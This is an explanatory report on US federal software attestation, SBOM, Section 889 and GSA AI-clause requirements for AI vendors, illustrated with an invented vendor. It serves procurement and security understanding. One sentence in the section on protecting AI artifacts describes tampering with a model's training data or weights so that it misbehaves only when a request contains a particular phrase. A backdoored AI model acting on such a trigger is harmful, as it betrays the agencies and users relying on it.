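# Secure software attestation and supply-chain requirements for AI vendors to the US government

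## What are these requirements, and whom do they bind?

Companies that sell software to the US government may have to state how they develop a product, list its components, and keep equipment from certain foreign companies out of the product and their own offices. Officials wrote most of these requirements for ordinary software and telecommunications equipment, but many also apply to companies that sell artificial intelligence to federal agencies. Since October 2026, some of those companies have also been subject to a contract clause written for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

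Vought (2026) acknowledged in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that agencies depend heavily on commercial hardware and software. They therefore have to rely on the producers to make it secure. The current round of rule-making began in May 2021, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021). In it, he complained that commercial software often lacked "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Software De-Simplified*, links the measures that followed the order to the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software update that agencies then installed.

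Four federal bodies are mainly responsible for these requirements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, oversees agencies' spending and management and can set information-security standards for them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian agencies' networks and wrote the attestation form that software suppliers signed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical guidance, including the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), the set of practices on which the form is based. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other agencies can buy.

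### How a purchasing rule reaches a company

In September 2022, Shalanda Young, then director of OMB, issued memo M-22-18 to the heads of executive departments and agencies. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) required each agency to obtain a self-attestation before using software from outside suppliers. A self-attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows stated practices, made without an outside check. OMB does not regulate software companies, so the duty lay with the agency, which also had to ask OMB for any extension or waiver. A company that declined to sign broke no law, but it stood to lose the sale, a serious consequence for a firm with many federal customers.

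Contracts bind companies directly. The Department of Defense, GSA and NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, and the FAR Council steers changes to it. The contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, puts the relevant standard clauses from the FAR into each contract, and the company must then comply with them. Some clauses include a flowdown, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, so a rule can bind firms that have never dealt with the government.

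Biden intended attestation to become a contract requirement. His 2021 order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to recommend clause language to the FAR Council, and it directed agencies to remove non-complying products from their standing contracts once a rule was final. The Council opened case 2023-002. The agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed it at the proposed-rule stage that September, and the law firm Wiley described it as open the following January in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Because there was no final rule, OMB could end the government-wide attestation requirement with a two-page memo. OMB cannot end Section 889, the ban on certain telecommunications equipment, this way because Congress enacted it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019.

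Since 2025, agencies have also relied on class deviations, which let an agency depart from the published regulation for a whole category of contracts. The FAR Council is rewriting the entire FAR under President Trump's Executive Order 14275. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes this as the most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years. According to the National Law Review, the Council first posted model texts online, and agencies had 30 days to adopt them through their own class deviations. Formal proposals for public comment began to appear only on 23 June 2026.

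Because of this order of events, the published code can mislead a supplier. Part 40 of the FAR is titled "Information Security and Supply Chain Security", but the codified version contained only rules on drones when LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) described it in July. By then, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) had instructed the Pentagon's contracting officers to use the revised part instead of the codified one. To know its duties, a supplier has to read the clauses in its own contract.

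GSA also chose a class deviation for its AI clause. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is effectively policy until GSA rescinds it or puts it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

### What a buyer can learn from each requirement

An attestation describes the practices a supplier follows in developing its software. The supplier might state, for example, that it builds the software in an environment separate from its other systems. If the claim is false, the buyer has a named party to hold responsible. But the buyer learns very little about the particular version it is about to install, since a firm can follow every practice on the form and still ship a flaw or code that an intruder has altered. No one outside the company has to verify the claim, although Young let agencies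 require a third-party assessment for products that were critical enough.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with US and foreign partner agencies, defines it as a nested inventory in which software consists of components, which may have subcomponents, and so on. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used piece of open-source code, an agency that holds SBOMs can search them for the component instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

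A software bill of materials (SBOM) doesn't show how carefully its components were written, and it may be incomplete. A digital signature can assure the recipient that the SBOM hasn't changed since its author created it, but not that the author listed every component. CISA placed checks for missing components outside the scope of its minimum elements, though it pointed buyers towards tools that analyse the finished program for unlisted parts. TechInformed reported this gap under the headline *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

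Bans on sources restrict technology based on its origin. Section 889 restricts telecommunications and video surveillance equipment and services from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese companies, known in the rules as covered equipment. *Section 889 Policies*, on the government's acquisition website, sets out the section's two parts. Part A forbids agencies to buy anything that uses covered equipment as a substantial or essential component of a system, or as critical technology within one. Part B forbids them to contract with a company that itself uses covered equipment in that way, whatever the company sells. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the government can also issue more targeted exclusion orders, which bar a named supplier or product from federal purchasing.

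A ban gives the buyer some assurance that a feared source is absent, but how much depends on how thoroughly the contractor searches. Section 889 requires only a reasonable inquiry, meaning the contractor must check the information it already has but need not conduct an audit. The ban doesn't address goods from permitted companies, so it wouldn't help if foreign hackers broke into an American supplier that owns no covered equipment.

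Nearly all of these requirements start from the supplier's own account, so a company that has not noticed an intruder will complete every document in good faith without reporting the intrusion.

### Which instruments are in force

Section 889 predates Biden's order. Part A took effect on 13 August 2019 and Part B a year later, and both remain in force. In 2023, FAR rules added further bans to contracts. An interim rule barred TikTok and other ByteDance applications, and a rule published in October implemented exclusion orders (Federal Register, 2023).

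The attestation requirement did not last as long. CISA and OMB released the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024. Days before leaving office, Biden called for stricter measures in Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). Trump rescinded large portions of the order that June, and OMB withdrew the attestation requirement in January 2026, though agencies may still choose to use the form.

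Two of the proposals in the table below would extend or rearrange the bans. One would restrict purchases of certain chips, as DLA Piper summarises in *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026). The other would gather Section 889, the exclusion orders and several other prohibitions into Part 40 of the FAR, as Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*.

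| Date | Instrument | Standing at the end of 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity | Binding, with later amendments | Agencies |
| September 2022 | OMB memo M-22-18, requiring attestations | Withdrawn, January 2026 | Nobody now; agencies before |
| October 2023 | FAR rule on exclusion orders | Binding | Contractors |
| March 2024 | Attestation form | Optional | Suppliers, if an agency asks |
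| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 | Largely withdrawn, June 2025 | Agencies, for what remains |
| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306, amending 14144 | Binding | Agencies, NIST above all |
| January 2026 | OMB memo M-26-05, replacing M-22-18 | Binding | Agencies |
| February 2026 | FAR rule on semiconductors | Proposed | Contractors, if it becomes final |
| May 2026 | SBOM for AI guidance from CISA and its G7 partners | Optional | Nobody |
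| June 2026 | Consolidated FAR Part 40 | Proposed; class deviations already bind | Contractors |
| July 2026 | CISA's 2026 SBOM minimum elements | Optional | Suppliers, if an agency asks |
| October 2026 | GSA's AI clause | Binding where a contract contains it | Contractors selling AI |

The duties that apply to companies without an agency request are therefore mostly bans on certain sources, and GSA's clause is the main new duty. Each agency now decides whether to ask how a company builds its software and what it lists in an SBOM. M-26-05 still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and to write assurance policies that fit their own risks.

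### What an AI company has to protect

An ordinary program follows instructions that programmers write line by line, whereas an AI model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training until the model's output fits the training data. An engineer can open the file of weights, but can't tell what the model will do by reading the numbers in the way that one can by reading source code.

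A model artifact is any file that a trained model consists of or ships with. The weights are the most valuable artifact. Others include the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, the configuration file, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the original ones. The training pipeline consists of the raw data and the code, machines and people that turn it into weights.

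An attacker can steal a model or tamper with it. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished product without paying to train it, and a customer would have no reason to notice because the vendor's service continues as before. An attacker who changes the data, code or weights can make the model misbehave, perhaps only when a user's request contains a particular phrase, which harms the agency relying on it. Preventing theft requires keeping files secret, while preventing tampering requires keeping them unchanged and being able to show it. Protection against tampering is just as necessary for a model that anyone may download.

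Young's 2022 memo, which covers software in general, opens by warning that state and criminal actors steal sensitive information and intellectual property and compromise the integrity of government systems. An agency buying software cares mostly about the second danger, because it wants to know that the product it installs is sound. It tends to see the loss of a supplier's trade secrets as the supplier's problem.

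### The example vendor

This section uses an invented vendor to show what each rule covers. The vendor sells a federal agency an AI assistant that staff use through a web browser to search, summarise and draft documents. The vendor hosts the service, so the agency never receives the model's files.

The vendor downloaded an open-weight model, which GSA's clause defines as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. It has no contract with the model's developer beyond the public licence. The vendor then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of good answers to office questions, using machines in rented data centres. Workers at a data-labelling contractor abroad wrote and ranked those examples. The code around the model is partly the vendor's own and partly open-source packages that volunteers and other companies maintain.

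The new clause applies if the agency buys through a GSA contract that contains it, because it covers generative assistants that take in or produce government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Wiley's summary, says contractors need not pass down the clause's requirements on foreign origin and control for open-source components, or for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. The vendor's open-source packages may qualify for this exception. Its base model does not because, as Will points out, the exception excludes models that publish only their weights. The labelling contractor probably falls outside the clause if it never handles government data, because GSA defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles such data. It can still affect how the assistant behaves, since its workers produced the examples the model learned from.

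Section 889 applies to the vendor no matter which agency is buying, but the vendor must provide an attestation or an SBOM only if that agency chooses to ask for one.

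## What did the attestation form make a software company sign?

Before OMB withdrew M-22-18, the example vendor would have had to sign the attestation form, or offer an accepted substitute, for an agency to use its assistant. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-23-16; Young, 2023) amended the original rule in June 2023 and settled most disputes about which products it covered.

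### Which software needed an attestation

Both memos define software broadly, to include firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, as well as products that contain software. An agency needed an attestation for any software developed after 14 September 2022, the date of M-22-18. Older software needed one once its producer released a major new version, such as 3.0 after 2.5.

Those tests suit software that arrives in numbered releases, but an online service can change every day without getting a new version number. CISA's first draft of the form therefore added software whose code the producer changes continuously. This went further than M-22-18, as LexBlog's *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* (2023) noted. A month later, Young extended the rule to match, covering older hosted services that deploy continuous updates. Continuous updates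 would put the example vendor's assistant in scope whatever its launch date.

The final version, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), lists four exemptions:

- software that federal agencies develop themselves
- open-source software that an agency obtains freely and directly
- open-source or proprietary components from third parties inside the product an agency uses
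- software that anyone can obtain free of charge

The last exemption covered free proprietary products such as web browsers. Young reasoned that users of a free browser have no chance to negotiate with its producer, so an agency couldn't realistically get a signature. The agency still had to assess the risk of using it. Free trials of products that normally cost money stayed in scope, since their sellers have a reason to cooperate. The exemption thus depended more on the government's bargaining power than on the danger, because browsers constantly handle untrusted material from the internet.

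Software that a contractor wrote for an agency counted as the agency's own only if the agency could ensure secure practices throughout the software's life, from requirements to maintenance. The agency's chief information officer decided doubtful cases.

Young made the company that sells the finished product responsible for its open-source components, reasoning that this company is best placed to secure the product. The volunteers who maintain the example vendor's packages wouldn't have to sign anything, and neither would any company that sells it a component. The vendor would have to sign statements about how it chooses and checks those packages and components. It couldn't exempt its own library by packaging it separately, because a component counts as third-party only if someone else developed it.

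### The framework behind the form

CISA drew the form's statements from the SSDF. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) divides the framework's practices into four groups. "Prepare the Organization" (PO) covers people, tools and working environments. "Protect the Software" (PS) covers keeping code safe from tampering and unauthorised access. "Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW) covers design, coding and testing, and "Respond to Vulnerabilities" (RV) covers flaws found after release. The groups contain 19 practices, which break down into 42 tasks. Task PS.1.1, for instance, is to store code so that only authorised people and tools can access it. Each task comes with examples of how a company might carry it out, none of them compulsory.

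An appendix matches the form's statements to 31 of the 42 tasks. The other 11 include training developers, modelling possible attacks before writing code, and tracing the root causes of past flaws, so a company could sign without having done any of these three.

Souppaya and colleagues wrote the SSDF as advice, not as a statement for people to sign. They say it is not meant as a checklist, expect companies to apply each practice with different degrees of rigour, and let each company define terms such as "sensitive data". CISA had to turn this advice into statements that could be true or false, and it added qualifiers that kept much of the flexibility.

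In December 2025 NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of the framework, announced in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025). The draft adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable software updates, and NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026. The form's appendix still refers to the tasks in version 1.1.

### Secure environments for developing and building software

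The first statement is that the company develops and builds the software in secure environments. A build environment is the set of machines that turn source code into the finished program. An intruder who controls one of them can alter the program without changing the source code, so a reviewer reading the code would not see the alteration. CISA lists six actions as the minimum for securing these environments.

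The company must separate and protect each environment. The corresponding task, PO.5.1, suggests dividing the network so that an intruder on a developer's laptop cannot reach the build servers. It also suggests limiting internet connections and keeping people from logging in to build systems directly.

The company must also regularly log, monitor and audit "trust relationships", meaning the permissions that give accounts and machines access to an environment or to one another. For example, if a build server automatically accepts code from a repository, someone has to check regularly that it should still do so. This requirement is also based on PO.5.1.

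Access to the environments must require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a physical key. It must also be conditional, so that the system can reject a correct password from an unknown device. CISA cites PO.5.1 here and also PO.5.2, the task on securing developers' and testers' computers.

The fourth action requires the company to take "consistent and reasonable steps" to document software that creates undue risk inside these environments and to use as little of it as possible. An abandoned plug-in on a build server would probably count, even though it never becomes part of the product the customer receives.

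The company also attests that it encrypts sensitive data, such as credentials, "to the extent practicable and based on risk". CISA asks for less here than the example Souppaya and colleagues give for the underlying task, PO.5.2, which is to encrypt all sensitive data in storage and in transit.

Finally, the company must continuously monitor operations and alerts and respond "as necessary" to suspected and confirmed incidents. Besides the two PO.5 tasks, CISA cites PO.3.2 and PO.3.3, which cover running development tools safely and configuring them to record their activity. Those records would matter if anyone questioned the attestation.

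Some of the six actions are stricter than others. A company without multi-factor authentication on its build servers could not honestly sign, because CISA made no exception for cost or practicality. Leaving some credentials unencrypted might be defensible, because the encryption requirement takes practicability and risk into account. The requirements to separate environments and regularly audit access are also fairly strict, although CISA doesn't specify how often "regularly" means.

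### Trusted source code and provenance

The second statement commits the company to "a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source code supply chains". The company must use automated tools or comparable processes to address the security of its own code and third-party components, and to manage related vulnerabilities. CISA ties this statement to 13 tasks from all four groups of the SSDF.

In Souppaya and colleagues' examples, the company keeps its code in a repository that records every change and who made it, and the code's owner approves changes by others (PS.1.1). The company publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, so that customers can check whether a release arrived unaltered (PS.2.1). It reviews each outside component in the context of its intended use (PW.4.1), then keeps checking for unfixed vulnerabilities and for signs that the maintainers have stopped work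 (PW.4.4). If it can't confirm where a ready-made program file came from, it can verify the source code and build the file itself.

The example vendor attests here only to a "good-faith effort," so its statement would remain true if it screened every open-source package and a malicious one still got through. The statement would be false if the vendor owned a scanning tool but nobody had switched it on. This is a reasonable requirement for a company that relies on code from thousands of strangers, but it doesn't guarantee to the agency that the effort worked.

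In the third statement, the company says it maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components. The SSDF's definition of provenance covers a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and may include the people and processes that modified it. For a package in the example vendor's assistant, a basic record would give the version, where the vendor downloaded it and the date. A fuller record would also show who wrote the code and how it changed.

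The main task behind this statement, PS.3.2, is to collect, safeguard, maintain and share provenance data, for example in an SBOM, but the signer promises only to maintain the data. An agency that wanted to see the records had to ask for them separately. M-22-18 let agencies require an SBOM, or other artifacts such as the results of automated checks on source code, where they thought it necessary.

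CISA also softened this statement in the final form by adding "to the greatest extent feasible", a limit that neither draft had. The change is partly justified because packages depend on other packages, often several layers deep, and the deepest may have anonymous authors. Honest signers might have refused to make an unqualified promise. But the company judges what is feasible, and the form has no space for it to say where its records stop. A company that tracks every layer and one that tracks only the packages it installs directly could both sign the same statement.

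### Checking for vulnerabilities

In the last statement, the company says that it uses automated tools or comparable processes to look for flaws an attacker could exploit, both on an ongoing basis and before each release. It also says that it has a policy or process for dealing with discovered flaws before release, and that it runs a vulnerability disclosure programme, through which outside researchers can report flaws, and handles their reports in a timely fashion.

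CISA links this statement to 19 SSDF tasks, more than any other statement on the form. They include reviewing the software's design (PW.2.1), analysing its code (PW.7.2) and testing the running program (PW.8.2). Souppaya and colleagues suggest having experts search the code for backdoors and feeding the program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Other tasks cover safe default settings (PW.9.1 and PW.9.2) and setting up a disclosure policy (RV.1.3).

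A signer promises to have a policy or process for handling flaws before release, not to fix every one. Under task RV.2.2, a company may decide to accept a risk instead of removing it. So the example vendor could ship a version with a known weakness, as long as it had found the weakness through its regular checks and followed its own policy in deciding to ship.

The word "timely" is similarly loose. The first draft, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2023), used it without specifying a timeline. CISA later tied it to the timelines in the company's own disclosure programme or policy. That helps an agency hold a company to a 90-day deadline the company has published, but a company that sets no deadline still only has to be "timely".

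### Who signs, and what the signature covers

All four statements follow a clause in which the signer attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices. The signer must be the chief executive or a designee who works for the company and has authority to bind it. Signers will usually depend on what engineers have told them, and the knowledge qualifier protects them if they repeat an honest mistake. The form warns that a wilfully false statement may be a crime.

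CISA changed this part of the form repeatedly. Federal News Network reported that CISA had received more than 100 public comments on the first draft before issuing the second in November 2023. The second draft, as filed with OMB, was the strictest of the three about who could sign, allowing only the chief executive or chief operating officer.

| Point | April 2023 draft | November 2023 draft | March 2024 final form |
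|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | Chief executive, or an employee as designee | Chief executive or chief operating officer | Chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company |
| "To the best of my knowledge" | Absent | In the closing declaration | Before all four statements |
| Provenance | No qualifier | No qualifier | "To the greatest extent feasible" |
| Code that the note to signers mentions | Code the producer developed | No limit stated | Code the producer developed |
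| Agencies to notify of a lapse | All affected agencies | All affected agencies | Agencies that received the form from the producer |

Most of the final changes made the form easier to sign. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* noted that some matched comments on the drafts. The narrower duty to notify was probably the most practical change, since a company that sells through resellers may not know every agency that uses its product.

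The signer also promises that the company will notify each agency to which it submitted the form if it stops using the practices consistently. According to a footnote, the attestation remains binding for future versions of the named product until the company gives that notice. A service that changes daily needs this arrangement, because nobody could sign a new form for every update. It also means that an agency that hears nothing has to assume, possibly for years, that the company still follows the practices.

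The company must notify the agency when its practices lapse, and a break-in is not necessarily a lapse. If hackers entered the example vendor's build servers while the vendor was still logging, monitoring and encrypting as before, the form would not require it to tell the agency. Any duty to do so would have to come from another clause or law.

A company could choose to have a single form cover one product, several products or everything it made. Young had encouraged broad attestations that a company could give to every agency it sold to. A company-wide form saved paperwork, but the chief executive had to be confident about every development team, including any from a recent acquisition.

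### Alternatives to signing

A company could replace its own statement with a third-party assessment, and the agency could insist on one. The assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official. The assessor had to check every element of the form against NIST's guidance. The company then ticked a box and attached the assessment, and did not need to sign.

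An outside assessment is better evidence than a company's own account, but this option had limits. FedRAMP assessors normally measure how securely a company runs a cloud service, while the SSDF covers how a company develops software. The newsletter Resilient Cyber pointed out that FedRAMP's security requirements do not correspond one to one with the SSDF. A cloud provider that already had FedRAMP approval might therefore need further assessment. The newsletter also noted that FedRAMP had approved only around 300 online software services in more than a decade, in a market with tens of thousands of suppliers. For most companies, signing the form was far cheaper than an outside assessment.

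The form's promise to notify agencies of a later lapse appears above the signature line, in the part that a company using an assessor leaves unsigned. On a plain reading, such a company does not promise in the form to give that notice, although it offers stronger evidence about its past practices.

A company that could not truthfully make all the statements could instead identify the practices it did not follow, document what it was doing to reduce the resulting risk, and submit a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing the gaps. Under M-22-18, the agency could keep using the software if it found these documents satisfactory. Young also told agencies to keep the documents from public view, since they describe the company's weak points.

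M-23-16 made this route harder. An agency that accepted a plan now had to ask OMB for an extension at the same time and enclose a copy of the plan. If it didn't ask, the plan was invalid and the agency had to stop using the software. It also had to stop if it found the company's documents unsatisfactory. Young described the arrangement as a way to work with producers who did not yet meet the requirements "but plan to do so", so it didn't cover a company that refused to meet them. When several agencies depended on the same product, OMB could appoint one to deal with the producer for all of them.

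Agencies could also apply for a waiver of a specific requirement, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. The director of OMB would consider each request in consultation with the president's national security adviser. Because waivers required such senior review, agencies had good reason to press their suppliers to sign the form instead.

### Deadlines and collection

The original timetable proved unrealistic. Young gave CISA 120 days, until January 2023, to prepare a common form. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software, which an earlier OMB memo had defined, and a year to collect them for all other software in scope. CISA did not publish a first draft of the form until April 2023. Young issued M-23-16 on 9 June, two days before the first collection deadline, when there was still no final form to sign.

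The new deadlines ran from the day OMB approved the form under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from the public. Agencies then had three months to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest. The form came out in March 2024, about 14 months later than first planned. Howard, in *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*, gave the first deadline as 8 June 2024, which would put the second at 8 September.

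CISA opened an online repository for completed forms on 18 March, according to its *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). A producer could upload its form there once instead of sending it to each customer. Agency staff could review the entries and add notes. Producers and agency staff both needed an account with multi-factor authentication, according to CISA's *RSAA User Guide* (2024).

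Agencies also set up their own procedures. GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) reproduced the common form under a GSA form number and gave an email address for companies that could not use the repository. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) included guidance on plans of action. It was signed on 31 May, about a week before the date Howard gave for critical software.

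The official estimate was 3 hours and 20 minutes per form, including time to search for and gather the information, and it stayed the same from the first draft to the last. That is plausible for a company that already knows how its teams work and only needs to fill in the details. It is too short for a new internal review of 31 SSDF tasks, so officials presumably expected signers to rely on what their companies had already documented.

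It is unclear how many companies signed. Under M-23-16, OMB was to begin collecting figures by June 2024 on extensions, waivers, plans of action and the number of products that fell short of the minimum at each agency. Neither OMB nor CISA appears to have published any totals. The federal data catalogue's entry for CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, last modified in August 2025, lists the data as non-public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of the software in use had an attestation when OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026, or how often companies had admitted that they could not sign.

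## Why was the attestation requirement withdrawn, and what can agencies still ask for?

In January 2025 the Biden administration planned outside checks on the attestation form, whose main weakness was that nobody outside the company that signed it routinely checked its claims. Within about a year, the Trump administration had dropped both the planned checks and the requirement that agencies collect the form. Agencies may still ask for almost everything they could before, but each agency now decides for itself.

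### The plan to check what suppliers signed

According to the text of Executive Order 14144 in the Federal Register, some suppliers committed to following security practices but did not fix well-known flaws that attackers could exploit. Biden therefore wanted more assurance that suppliers of critical services were doing what they attested to.

OMB had 30 days to recommend a contract clause to the FAR Council. Under the clause, a software company would have sent CISA a machine-readable attestation, a list of its civilian agency customers, and "high-level artifacts" to support the attestation. These artifacts are records that show a company follows a practice, not model artifacts. The example vendor might have sent a summary of its automated code scans.

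CISA would have checked every attestation for completeness and continuously tested a sample against the supporting records. If the records were insufficient, CISA would have notified the supplier and the contracting agency, then considered the supplier's response. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results along with the supplier's name and the software version. Biden also encouraged the Director to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

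The arrangement resembled income tax, where the authorities accept most returns but audit a few. It would have given companies a reason to be careful before signing. Its value as evidence was limited, though, because CISA would have worked from records the companies supplied, and the order did not provide for inspecting their build servers.

Biden also told NIST to update the SSDF. He conceded that secure development practices alone were not enough against determined state hackers, so the update had to cover software delivery and the security of the software itself. OMB would then add selected practices from the new version to M-22-18, and CISA would revise its attestation form to match.

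### What the June 2025 order removed

If OMB and the FAR Council had met their deadlines, the Council would have finished reviewing the clause in mid-June 2025. On 6 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). It deleted subsections 2(a) and 2(b) of Biden's order, which contained the whole plan for submitting and checking attestations. Trump kept NIST's work on the SSDF but left out the steps that would have turned it into requirements.

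| Step | Executive Order 14144 | After Executive Order 14306 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause on attestations and supporting records | OMB to recommend wording within 30 days | Deleted |
| CISA's checks, with published results | CISA to set up a programme within 30 days of a FAR change | Deleted |
| NIST guidance, with industry, on applying the SSDF | Consortium within 60 days | Consortium by 1 August 2025 |
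| Preliminary update of the SSDF | Within 180 days | By 1 December 2025 |
| Final update of the SSDF | Within 120 days of the preliminary one | Same |
| New SSDF practices in M-22-18 and the form | OMB within 120 days of the final update, then CISA | Omitted |

The drafters almost certainly meant to replace Biden's original subsection 2(c), on the SSDF, because the new text repeats its tasks for NIST with later dates. The wording is confusing because one passage renumbers that subsection as 2(a), and a later passage then replaces "subsection 2(c)". Read literally, the later passage would replace a subsection on open-source software and leave the old SSDF steps in place, including the one on M-22-18.

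The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) described Trump's executive order as a break with earlier administrations, which had tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level. Trump was passing responsibilities to industry or removing them. The White House complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in a fact sheet quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order*.

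The June order left M-22-18 unchanged, so agencies had to keep collecting attestations for another seven months even though the plan to check them was gone.

### What M-26-05 changed

On 23 January 2026, OMB Director Vought rescinded M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. He repeated the fact sheet's phrase almost word for word and added that the process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also said the old policy had kept agencies from developing assurance requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

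The complaint about tailoring is only partly convincing, because M-22-18 set a minimum and left agencies free to ask for SBOMs and outside assessments as well. Vought may have meant that collecting forms took up staff time that agencies needed for more ambitious work. That could well be true of a small agency, but he gave no examples or figures.

Vought was right that M-22-18 was about software. It covered firmware, the software built into devices, but did not address where chips or circuit boards came from. M-26-05 does fairly little to correct this. Agencies must include hardware in their inventories and assurance policies, and Vought pointed them to a 2023 CISA framework for listing hardware components, but he did not require them to ask suppliers for such a list.

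M-26-05 strictly requires only the inventories and the assurance policies. Agencies "should" also validate a provider's security, starting from a comprehensive risk assessment. Vought set no deadline for the new policies and did not ask agencies to send them to OMB.

The rest is optional. An agency may use the attestation form, refer to the SSDF, or write a contract term requiring a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) found only one limit on, or clarification of, this discretion. An agency that wants SBOMs from a cloud provider should specify that they describe the "runtime production environment", the software running when customers use the service.

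The example vendor hosts its assistant and may change it every day, so an SBOM made from the vendor's code repository could omit the operating system on its servers or list a package that the vendor removed last week. A list of what is running now would be more useful to an agency checking whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts that Executive Order 14028 directed OMB to require agencies to comply with NIST's software security guidance, and that OMB issued M-22-18 to do so. Trump's June order amended two other orders but not 14028, and Vought did not explain how a memo that makes the SSDF optional satisfies 14028.

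### The case for withdrawal

Much of the public argument appeared in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the move away from "prescriptive mandates". Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, another industry group, said the form had been hard to implement consistently and had diverted resources from managing real risks.

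Ari Schwartz, who runs the cybersecurity practice at the law firm Venable, said that some agencies stressed different parts of the requirements or sent suppliers further questions even after CISA had produced a common form. He said the paperwork was still substantial for a company with many products, each in several versions. Companies also told him that agencies had asked them to attest to products "well past their end of life", which had security flaws that made an honest attestation impossible.

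This last complaint probably reflects how agencies applied the rule more than the rule itself. M-22-18 covered older software only if it received a new version or continuous updates, and a product that its maker had long since stopped supporting would rarely have received either. Even so, such a request was a real problem for a supplier, because the official making it also controlled the sale.

### The case against

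Former officials objected most strongly. James Lewis, a former official now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, called the decision to withdraw the requirement "idiocy". Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, told Cybersecurity Dive that attestation had been a step toward more secure software, and that removing it without a replacement was "an unequivocal step backward". He saw the signed form as a backstop that made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that failed to meet its obligations.

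Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software transparency, defended the common standard. He said the form helped agencies that lacked the resources to design their own approach to risk and spared suppliers from meeting dozens of different sets of requirements.

The form had some support from industry too. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, executive director of the secure software development industry body SAFECode, wrote that his organisation had not found attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only part of the SSDF. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and one attestation was valid for the entire government. If each agency writes its own version, suppliers will have to analyse and answer each one separately. Lipner thought they could better spend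 that time making software secure.

The two sides disagree about the size of the burden partly because they are counting different things. Leiserson said it took about three hours to complete one form, in line with the official estimate, whereas Schwartz was describing companies with large catalogues of products. Lewis thought the real burden was the fear of liability for a false statement. If he is right, the form was putting pressure on suppliers, as its designers wanted.

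The form could hardly have both required little work and changed practices at the same company, which is awkward for its defenders. If signing took three hours because a company already followed the practices, the form didn't change much there. Where it did lead a company to improve its build servers or start tracking components, the work took far more than three hours.

The two camps largely agree about the risk of fragmentation. Bitko urged the White House to guard against a patchwork of agency requirements, and Schwartz warned that agencies going in different directions could increase the burden on companies without improving security. Schwartz hoped agencies would settle on broadly similar expectations and put them in contracts, while Henry Young wanted requirements based on risk levels and international standards. The industry groups' call for uniformity is odd given that they celebrated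 the end of the one government-wide form, but it makes sense if they objected mainly to the form's contents.

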